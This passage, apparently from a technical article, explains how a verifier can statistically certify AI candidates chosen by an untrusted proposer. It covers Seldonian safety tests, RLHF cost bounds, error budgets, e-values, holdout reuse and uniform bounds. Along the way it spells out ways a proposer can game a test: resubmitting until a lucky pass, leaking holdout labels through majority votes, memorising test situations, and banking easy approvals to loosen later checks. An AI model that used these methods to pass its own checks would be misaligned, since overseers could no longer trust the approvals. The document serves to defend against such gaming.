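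This argument doesn't depend on how many candidates the search compared. A candidate chosen from a billion needs the same 299 clean runs as a guess, whereas a union bound over a million candidates requires 1,673 for each. A lucky winner from the earlier thousand candidates, which all fail 2% of the time, has only a 0.23% chance of passing 300 fresh runs, and the lookup table that memorised the test situations fails on its first fresh run.

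The samples have to be independent of the search, and drawing them after the candidate is committed does not ensure this. If the simulator's random seed is predictable, the proposer can work out the test situations before the verifier generates them. Old records can be used if the proposer has never had access to them or to anything computed from them.

The verifier must also settle its own choices before drawing the sample. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study systems that act only when a confidence score is high enough. They say the verifier must fix the score, the division of cases into groups with separate guarantees, the order in which to try thresholds, and the distribution of cases.

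Splitting the data leaves less for the search, and a good candidate may still fail the test. Priye and colleagues calculate how many test cases give a good candidate an 80% chance of passing when the allowed error rate is 10% and the confidence is 95%. A candidate with a true error rate of 5% needs 179. If fifty groups each need a guarantee, and all fifty guarantees must hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 450 cases, or 13,407 if the true error rate in those groups is 9%. A proposer therefore does better to look for candidates with error rates well below the limit than for the highest scorer that barely meets it.

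### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, turned this into a general recipe for machine learning. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a function $g$ that measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values counting as unacceptable, and a tolerated error probability $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that turns data $D$ into a solution $a(D)$ is Seldonian if

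$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random data, so the requirement applies to the whole procedure, including its search. An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), explains that restricting the search to solutions that each look safe with confidence $1-\delta$ is not enough, because the chance of returning an unsafe solution can then be as high as $\delta$ times the number of possible solutions.

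A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the data into two independent parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Use $D_1$ to select one candidate that should perform well and also pass the coming test.
3. Use $D_2$ to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Step 2 may use the form of the test and the size of $D_2$ to predict how wide the bound will be and leave a margin, but it may not use the data in $D_2$. If step 2 chooses candidates poorly, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" more often, but the guarantee still holds because step 3 is valid for any candidate that $D_1$ could produce. With Hoeffding's inequality in step 3, the guarantee is exact. Student's t-test needs less data but assumes normally distributed averages. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that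 rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

One experiment used nine entrance exams to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05. Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

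"No Solution Found" is the fallback. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website gives two reasons why an algorithm may have to return it. The user's demands may contradict each other, as several common definitions of fairness do, or there may be too little data for the requested confidence. The framework counts this answer as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it meets the guarantee. The guarantee therefore has to come with some measure of usefulness. In practice, when an algorithm returns "No Solution Found", some existing system stays in use, and nobody has necessarily tested whether that system meets the limit.

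*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. The safety test alone would still work on such a solution, but only to accept or reject it.

### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce responses with high reward. The paper uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and requires the language model's average cost to stay below a threshold.

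During training, the algorithm adds a margin to the measured average cost. The margin combines four times the statistical uncertainty in a training batch with twice the uncertainty expected in the safety test. After training, the model answers prompts it has not seen, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

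To check the guarantee, they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a tolerated error probability of 10%. None of the 30 models was unsafe on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, which barely supports the 10% claim. The trials were also not fully independent, because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model. They are better evidence for the cautious training than for the test.

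A second experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. In a single trial at each of five thresholds, the method produced a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no margin and no final test, failed at the two strictest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's answers less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It rated them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

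The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and it limits only the average cost, so a model with a low average may still give a few very harmful answers. The cost model is a harder problem because it is trained on comparisons, which depend only on differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so an average cost below 0 has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF added terms that pushed the costs of harmful answers up and the costs of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. They also used the same cost model for training and testing. Testing on new prompts removes luck in the choice of prompts, but if training has found answers that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless, they will be rated as harmless in the test too.

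### Resubmission

The tests so far don't stop a proposer from trying again after a rejection. Suppose the allowed failure rate is just under 5%, and a test approves any candidate that completes 50 fresh runs without failure. A candidate with a failure rate of 5% passes 7.7% of the time. If a proposer submits 100 such candidates, each tested on its own fresh runs, at least one passes with probability 99.97%. This takes no skill or information, and the proposer could submit the same candidate 100 times. The 300-run test has the same weakness. If each candidate's failure rate is just above 1%, a false pass is more likely than not after fourteen submissions.

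The repair is an error budget over all attempts. The verifier decides how much total risk of a false pass it accepts, say 0.05, and gives attempt number $k$ the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac1{k+1}$, the shares add up to 0.05 however many attempts follow. By the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate ever passes is then at most 0.05. Attempt $k$ needs enough clean runs to bring a bad candidate's chance of passing below $\alpha_k$:

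| Attempt | Allowed chance of a false pass | Clean runs to exclude a 5% failure rate | Clean runs to exclude a 1% failure rate | Chance that a candidate with a 0.1% failure rate passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 | 368 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 | 766 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 239 | 1,216 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 328 | 1,673 | 19% |

The hundredth attempt needs little more than three times as many runs as the first. Bad candidates also take few runs to reject, since a test that allows no failures can stop at the first failure. At a failure rate of 5%, that comes after 20 runs on average. Good candidates need more runs, as the last column shows. If the verifier knows in advance that there will be at most 100 attempts, it can divide the error budget equally among them and require 149 clean runs for each at the 5% limit, but it has no error budget left for a 101st.

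Wu and colleagues prove that the attempts need not be independent, since fresh samples keep each test valid whatever happened before it. But the verifier has to reserve $\alpha_k$ before it sees any results, count failed and interrupted attempts, and never reset the counter after a restart. It also has to count all proposers' attempts together, because one proposer could otherwise return under several names.

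In an experiment with an image classifier, the procedure tested each candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the first candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old model was right on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher than its parent on the development data, but on the test draws it alone was right on 401 and the old model alone on 405, so the system kept the old model. The guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool.

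The budget can also do more harm than good. In simulations with changes of known value, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement when every attempt was tested separately at the 5% level. The budget cut this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all the difference came from changes with no effect, and the runs with a budget ended with lower scores because they rejected more real improvements. In one of these settings, a modest improvement passed 29% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth attempt. No test with the same number of samples could have passed it more than 14.6% of the time at that level.

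If the number of runs per attempt is capped, approvals eventually stop. A verifier limited to 1,000 runs per attempt can exclude a 1% failure rate up to the 33rd attempt, after which even zero failures is not strong enough evidence. The verifier in the running example, with 300 runs, cannot exclude that rate even on the first attempt. A longer test solves the problem, but resetting the total allowed error probability to 0.05 does not preserve the original guarantee across all attempts.

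### Limiting the share of bad approvals

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a weaker goal for AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. They limit the expected share of approved changes that are bad, rather than the chance of approving any bad change. The error level for the next test is then proportional to one plus the number of past approvals, so with the same budget left, a system with nine past approvals can use a level ten times as high as a system with none.

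The experiments compared the methods on three benchmarks with two language models, over 30 rounds of proposals and five repetitions. A simple rule accepted any change with a higher validation score, and on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. The new method reduced this to 2.78%. Of two strict methods with a budget over all rounds, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes in the whole experiment.

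The strict methods had only 200 validation examples. With that many paired comparisons and the budget above, the Hoeffding test that Wu and colleagues describe accepts a first candidate only if the measured gain exceeds 19 percentage points, and a thirtieth only if the gain exceeds 31 points. The new method's formal guarantee is much looser. It allows up to 30% of approved changes to be bad, and counts a change as bad only if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. The method also reuses the validation examples, which requires a further assumption about how much reuse can bias the scores.

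A limit on the share works well for changes that a user can easily undo. It works less well when the proposer is untrusted, because the proposer could first submit many small, genuine improvements to get a looser test for a dangerous change.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A verifier often wants to check results as they come in and stop when they are clear. With ordinary tests this is an error, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. The tester from the first section who planned 300 runs and extended to 473 after one failure made the same mistake.

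E-values make such extensions valid. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate is bad. An e-value of 20 is strong evidence against that hypothesis, because a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time.

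The standard explanation is a betting game. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each run at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the candidate were bad. After each run the tester stakes everything again in a new bet, so the gains and losses multiply. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) puts it, a clever choice of when to quit cannot make a fair game favourable. The expected wealth of the tester is therefore at most 1 at any stopping time, including one chosen by looking at the results. Ville's inequality goes further:

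$$P(\text{the wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha \quad \text{if the candidate is bad.}$$

For a limit of 1%, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by $1/0.99$ after a clean run and loses everything after a failure. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the bet multiplies the wealth by $0.99 \times 1/0.99 = 1$ on average, so it is fair. The wealth passes 20 after 299 clean runs in a row, so this bet is equivalent to the ordinary test.

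A more cautious bet multiplies the wealth by $0.999/0.99$ after a clean run and by $0.1$ after a failure. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. The average factor is again 1 at a failure rate of 1%, and lower at higher rates. The wealth reaches 20 after 332 clean runs, or after 587 runs if one of them fails. Fixed tests would need 299 and 473 runs, but the tester would have to choose between them in advance.

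In return for the extra runs, the tester can keep testing the same candidate. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% fails the fixed 300-run test 26% of the time, and the tester would then have to reject it and use another share of the error budget on a new attempt. In the betting test, its wealth tends to grow, so it eventually passes with probability 1, after about 445 runs on average. To combine the betting test with the division of the error budget across attempts, the tester passes attempt $k$ when its wealth reaches $20k(k+1)$, which is 40 for the first attempt and 202,000 for the hundredth. The candidate has to stay the same throughout an attempt, and a revised candidate starts a new attempt with 1 unit of wealth.

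For scores, Wu and colleagues let $X_i$ be the new system's score minus the old system's on case $i$, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the wealth by $1+\lambda X_i$. If the new system is no better, $X_i$ averages at most zero, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The best stake $\lambda$ depends on the unknown size of the improvement, so they split the initial wealth among several stakes and add up the results. Picking the most profitable stake afterwards would again select on luck.

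*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold $1/\alpha$ is stricter than necessary when the number of runs is capped. Some bad candidates end with wealth between zero and the threshold. That wealth counts toward the average of 1, so fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of bad candidates can have passed.

### What a rejection reveals

Every rejection gives the proposer some information. Suppose the proposer considers failure rates of 0.1% and 2% equally likely for a candidate. If the verifier reports only that the candidate failed the 300-run test, the probability of the 2% rate rises from 50% to 79%. If the verifier also publishes the situations in which the candidate failed, the proposer may learn exactly what to repair.

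With fresh samples and an error budget, neither disclosure weakens the guarantee. The published runs become part of $T$, the data the proposer has seen, and the next test uses new runs. A verifier can therefore release complete logs after each attempt, as long as it never tests on those runs again.

Complete logs reveal which kinds of situation the verifier samples. After a hundred rejections, a proposer may have noticed that the simulator never produces fog, and a candidate that fails only in fog would pass every fresh test. This is not a false pass under the error budget, because the failure rate is defined over the situations the verifier samples.

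## Reusing one test set when the proposer sees the results

A simulator can generate fresh samples for every attempt, but fresh samples are impractical when each test case is a patient, a crashed car, or a question that an expert wrote and checked by hand. In those settings, the verifier usually keeps one test set, scores every candidate on it and reports the score to the proposer. If the proposer uses those scores to design its next candidate, that candidate depends on the test cases, even if the proposer has never seen any of them. Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. Machine-learning researchers call the reserved test set a holdout set.

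### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose the test set has 1,000 cases, each with a hidden label of yes or no that someone chose by tossing a coin. Nothing predicts the labels, so every rule is right half the time on new cases. The proposer does the following:

1. It writes 400 rules that answer at random, submits each one and notes its score.
2. It replaces every rule that scored under half with its opposite.
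3. It submits the majority vote of the 400 resulting rules.

A random rule's score has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so after the flips the rules average 51.3% on the test set. On any one test case, about 205 of the 400 votes are then right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the vote gets about 69% of the test cases right. The flips carry no information about new cases, so the vote is right on those 50% of the time.

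The best of the 400 random rules would score only about 55%. The remaining 14 points come from combining many answers, each of which reveals a little about the labels. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of this example with a linear model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) discards the low-scoring rules instead of flipping them, which would give 64% here.

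Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the trick still works if the scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt n$, or 3 points for 1,000 cases. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to about five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt calculate that the trick still works at that precision for any test set of up to 10 billion cases. If the scores are exact, a proposer can change its answer on one case at a time. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.1 points, which reveals that case's label, so about 1,000 submissions reveal them all.

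### Counting what the proposer could have submitted

If the proposer fixes $k$ candidates before the verifier draws the test set, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit all the errors together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no score is further from the truth than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This error grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. When the proposer can respond to the scores, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The table compares the two for 1,000 test cases.

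| Scores revealed ($k$) | Largest error for $k$ candidates fixed in advance, at 95% confidence | Average excess of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |
| 4,000 | 7.7 points | 44 points |

The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) shows that nothing much worse than the majority vote can happen. Suppose the proposer is a fixed program whose first candidate doesn't depend on the test set. That candidate can get any of 1,001 scores, from 0 to 1,000 right answers, and each score leads to one particular second candidate. There are therefore at most 1,001 possible second candidates, about a million possible third ones, and so on. This tree of candidates is fixed before the verifier draws any test cases, so a union bound over the whole tree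 is valid.

The tree contains about $1{,}001^{k-1}$ candidates, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $k$. For 1,000 test cases, the resulting 95% bound already exceeds 10 points at the fourth submission. A verifier can get a tighter bound by giving answers that allow fewer possible histories, or by adding noise to its answers.

### Announcing only the verdict

Suppose the 300-run verifier returns only "approved" or "rejected", without a score, and retires the test set after the first approval. The proposer can then reach its hundredth attempt only after 99 rejections, so its candidates are the same as if it had listed them all in advance. The union bound for a fixed list therefore applies, and the 986 shared test situations that cover a list of a thousand candidates also cover a thousand sequential attempts.

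*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes this method for science, with journals keeping the reserved data and telling researchers only whether a hypothesis passed. The number of false hypotheses that researchers can test this way grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set. Approvals increase the amount of data needed more than rejections do, because each approval could have come at many different points in the sequence. To allow up to three approvals in a thousand attempts, the verifier has to cover about 167 million possible candidates, which takes 2,182 clean runs.

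The majority vote also needs only one bit per submission, whether the score was under half. But those bits are evenly split, so 400 submissions have $2^{400}$ possible histories. Verdicts are safe to reveal only when nearly all of them are the same, because few histories are then possible.

To reuse its cases, the verifier can reveal only whether it accepts or rejects each candidate, not which runs failed or how many. If it stops at the first failure, the test's duration also leaks information, because a candidate that passes more runs before failing takes longer to reject. The proposer will probably take longer to find a good candidate, because each rejection gives it less information.

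### The Ladder

Competition organisers want to release some scores because they need a public ranking. Blum and Hardt's Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the participant's best announced score by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a step of 2 points, the announced score can improve only about 50 times, however many candidates the participant submits, so the tree stays small.

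The worst-case error of the announced best score is then of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. It grows much more slowly with the number of submissions than $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it shrinks more slowly with the number of test cases than the error for candidates fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and reduced the rate to about $1/n^{0.4}$.

Nobody knows the right step beforehand, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that requires an improvement of about one standard error over the previous best. They ran the majority-vote attack against it with 4,000 test labels. The ordinary leaderboard's score drifted further from the true value with every submission, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin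 with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to honest entrants.

The Ladder keeps one record per participant, so a proposer with many accounts gets many records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Thresholdout

Researchers often want a numerical answer to each question and have a second data set that they can explore freely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this situation. Its inputs are a training set that the proposer may study, a holdout set that the proposer never sees, a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and an overfitting budget $B$. A query is any function that gives each case a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a candidate answers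 the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the average of the query on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than $T$ plus some random noise, it reports the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average plus noise, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

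The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and falls off exponentially on both sides. The noise added to the reported average has scale $\sigma$. The comparison uses two further draws, with scale $2\sigma$ for the threshold and $4\sigma$ for each query.

When a candidate does about as well on the holdout set as on the training set, the proposer learns almost nothing about the holdout set. It could have computed the training average itself, so the only new information is that the two averages roughly agree. Information leaks mainly when a candidate has overfitted the training set, and each such case counts against the budget.

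The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, a property first defined to protect people's records in databases. Replacing any one case in the holdout set changes the probability of each possible output by at most a small factor. Anything the proposer computes from the outputs has the same property, so the proposer can't tailor a candidate closely to particular test cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that a candidate produced this way scores nearly the same on the holdout set as on the whole population.

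The proof guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget $B$ runs out. The required size of the holdout set grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but for modest budgets it grows in proportion to $B$. For 400 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, its formula gives a holdout set of about 16 million cases. Drawing a new sample for each query would take 485 cases per query, or 194,000 in total. Because the constants in the formula are so large, the proven version saves data only when the queries outnumber the budget by about 3,000 to one.

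Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend these values for direct use, and they chose much looser settings for their experiment. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. A simulated analyst then built a classifier:

- It kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 attributes pass this check by luck.
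- From these it took the $k$ attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined them, using only the sign of each correlation.

The analyst used an ordinary holdout set to check 10,000 attributes, then scored the final classifier on the same set. With $k=500$, the classifier scored over 63%, though its true accuracy was 50%. It scored the same on the training set, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem.

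The same analyst then queried the holdout set through Thresholdout, with $T=0.04$. The classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, because the algorithm repeats the training score when the training and holdout scores differ by less than the threshold. In another run, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal that allowed an accuracy of at most about 61%, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment shows that the looser settings keep this analyst from overfitting, but it doesn't extend the proof to those settings.

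An untrusted proposer can also use up the budget on purpose by submitting candidates that overfit the training set. In addition, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen queries from $n$ cases.

### What reuse has done in practice

By these bounds, the best-known test sets in machine learning should have become useless long ago. Researchers scored thousands of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, and used the scores to design new models. To check for this problem, researchers built new test sets in 2018 and 2019 with the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new sets fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% for ImageNet.

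Reuse probably explains little of that fall. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so if adaptation were the cause, they should have lost the most accuracy. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least. The more likely explanation is that the new pictures differed slightly from the old ones, despite the care taken to match them.

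*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compares the public rankings of over one hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which came from a test set used only once, and also finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting, but they relied on individual cases.

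Similarity between models is part of the explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on the same picture 85% of the time on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Models that make the same mistakes also score too high by chance on the same test sets, so a thousand similar models are much less likely to produce a misleadingly high score than a thousand different ones. With ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, the ordinary union bound guarantees at most a 5% risk that any measured accuracy is off by more than 1 percentage point for up to about 257,000 models, if they are fixed in advance and have typical accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

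Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignores the exact scores of models that don't, is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect of reuse directly. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with text. In each run they drew 30 random settings of hyperparameters, which are values a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They selected the best setting once by score on a separate validation set and once by score on the test set, then compared the test scores of the two winners.

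| Benchmark | Average gain from choosing on the test set, by model | Runs where both methods gave the same test score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

Tuning on the test set gave a statistically significant gain for every model, but the gain was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The top-ranked model was the same whether all models were tuned on the test set or all on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they say so. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of tuning would still mislead. On MNIST-1D, for example, the second-best network scored 64.96% when tuned on the test set, above the 64.59% the best network scored when tuned on validation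 data.

### Proposers that aim at the score

This evidence describes people who wanted models that work, and it may not carry over to a program whose only goal is a high score. The 30 settings in each run of Fregonara and colleagues' experiment were random, so the experiment measured the optimizer's curse among 30 similar candidates. It didn't test a proposer that learns from each answer, as the majority vote does. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a weak test for this reason, and they cite evidence that Bayesian optimization, which uses past scores to choose the next setting, can substantially overfit a validation set.

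An optimizer may lack the protections found in practice. Researchers start from the same few designs, so their models make similar mistakes, whereas a search program can try candidates that differ in any way that helps. Researchers ignore most of the scores they see, but a program can use all of them, and the random rules in the majority vote were useful even though none was any good. A person submits perhaps dozens of models by hand, while a program can submit thousands overnight. A Kaggle entrant knows that fitting the public test set brings no reward, because the prize depends on a final one, but a proposer that gains from approval alone has no such reason to hold back.

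The outcome also depends on how directly the proposer can fit its candidate to the test. A proposer that chooses among 30 settings can try at most 30 candidates per search, and the models still learn from separate training data. To see how far overfitting could go, Fregonara and colleagues also trained models on the test cases themselves. Every model then scored 100% on the two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the text benchmarks. A proposer that sees only scores falls between these two cases, and each score it receives lets it fit the test more closely.

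## Bounds that cover every candidate the proposer could have chosen

A uniform bound holds with high probability simultaneously for every candidate the proposer could have submitted, so its guarantee is valid even if the proposer has read every test case. Using one requires a longer test, and the extra length depends on the number of possible candidates, regardless of how many the proposer tried.

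### The price of a bit of search

The union bound from the first section gives a simple formula for the extra length. If the verifier fixes a list of $M$ candidates beforehand and requires $n$ clean runs, the chance that any candidate with a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ passes is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $M e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this last expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

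$$n = \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Candidates on the list | Bits needed to name one | Clean runs for a 1% limit at 95% confidence | Limit that 300 clean runs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 991 | 3.2% |
| 1 million | 20 | 1,682 | 5.4% |
| $2^{100}$ | 100 | 7,232 | 21% |
| $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 | 69,615 | 90% |

(The first section gave 986 and 1,673 runs for a thousand and a million candidates. The formula gives slightly more because $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ is a little larger than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.)

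Each doubling of the list adds $\ln 2/\varepsilon$ required clean runs, or 69 at a limit of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Naming one candidate on a list of $2^b$ takes $b$ bits, so each bit of search requires 69 more clean runs at the 1% limit. A thousand bits encode 125 characters of plain text, so at that limit about 70,000 clean runs cover every proposal that fits in a sentence or two.

The same bound rules out the lookup table from the first section, which behaves correctly only in the 300 situations of the test. If each situation takes 32 bits to write down, the table takes 9,600 bits, and a test that covers all tables of that length needs about 666,000 clean runs. A longer table doesn't help the proposer, because each added situation takes another 32 bits and so raises the number of clean runs needed by about 2,200. This argument holds only if the situations are really random. If the simulator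 generates all its test situations from a 32-bit seed, a short program can store the seed and recreate them.

### Shorter candidates cost less

The verifier doesn't have to treat all candidates alike. It can give each candidate $a$ a weight $w(a)$, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow that candidate a share $\delta\, w(a)$ of the total error probability. By the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate passes is still at most $\delta$. The number of clean runs now depends on the candidate:

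$$n(a) = \frac{\ln(1/w(a)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A natural choice is $w(a) = 2^{-L}$ for a candidate whose description is $L$ bits long. An end marker ensures that no complete description is the beginning of another, so these weights add up to at most 1. One bound then covers descriptions of every length, and requires 7,232 runs for a candidate of 100 bits and 69,615 for one of 1,000. A verifier limited to 10,000 runs can consider candidates of up to 139 bits.

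Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use a version of this bound for programs that label data. If a program of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of size $|\Sigma|$ labels all $m$ examples correctly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new cases is at most

$$\frac{L\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}.$$

The factor $2L^2$ is needed because the length isn't known in advance. One of their tasks is to say whether the number of ones among ten particular bits of the input is odd, without being told which ten. For a compact program that solves it, the formula guarantees 99.5% accuracy from 100,000 examples, with a one in ten billion chance that the guarantee fails. A small neural network they trained on 100,000 examples of this task labelled them all correctly but scored between 49% and 54% on new ones. Labelling every training example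 correctly is strong evidence that a program of roughly a hundred characters will be accurate on new examples, but almost no evidence that a network with millions of parameters will be.

The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the samples. Otherwise the proposer could write its lookup table, add a command to the programming language that stands for the whole table, and call the result a one-word program. Even an untrusted proposer may choose the weights as long as it meets this deadline, because bad weights make the test longer but never make the bound false. A language model can also supply the weights, since it assigns a probability to every possible text. A program to which the model assigned probability $2^{-100}$ before the test then counts as 100 bits long, however many characters it has.

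Singhal and colleagues also use a language model in a way that keeps the correction for selection small. The model reads 100 labelled examples and proposes up to five programs. A separate set of 100 examples, whose results the model never sees, then picks the best. Only those five programs are tested on the second set, so the correction is 2.3 bits. If one of them gets all 100 validation cases right, its error rate is below 4.5%, with 95% confidence. Their own bound is looser, at 35 percentage points for these sample sizes, because it also has to hold when every program makes some errors. With OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and tool access, the method found programs with 100% test accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks.

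An agent that rewrites its own learning methods can enlarge the set of possible candidates as it goes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that guarantees that hold for every data distribution survive such changes if and only if the set of predictors the agent could reach has bounded capacity. Capacity is roughly the variety of results that the set can produce on a sample. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves validation results by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap. Weighting candidates by length can remove the need for the cap, but longer candidates then need more data, so no single sample size covers every predictor the agent could reach.

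### PAC-Bayes bounds

A proposer often ends up with many acceptable candidates, such as a range of settings that all had no failures in testing. A union bound still includes a penalty for selecting one of them. PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, can be tighter when the proposer draws at random from the acceptable candidates instead of naming one.

The verifier starts with a probability distribution $P$ over candidates, which it fixes before the test. After seeing all the results, the proposer names any other distribution $Q$, and the system draws a candidate at random from $Q$ each time it acts. Write $\hat p(Q)$ for the average observed failure fraction of candidates drawn from $Q$, and $p(Q)$ for their average true failure rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

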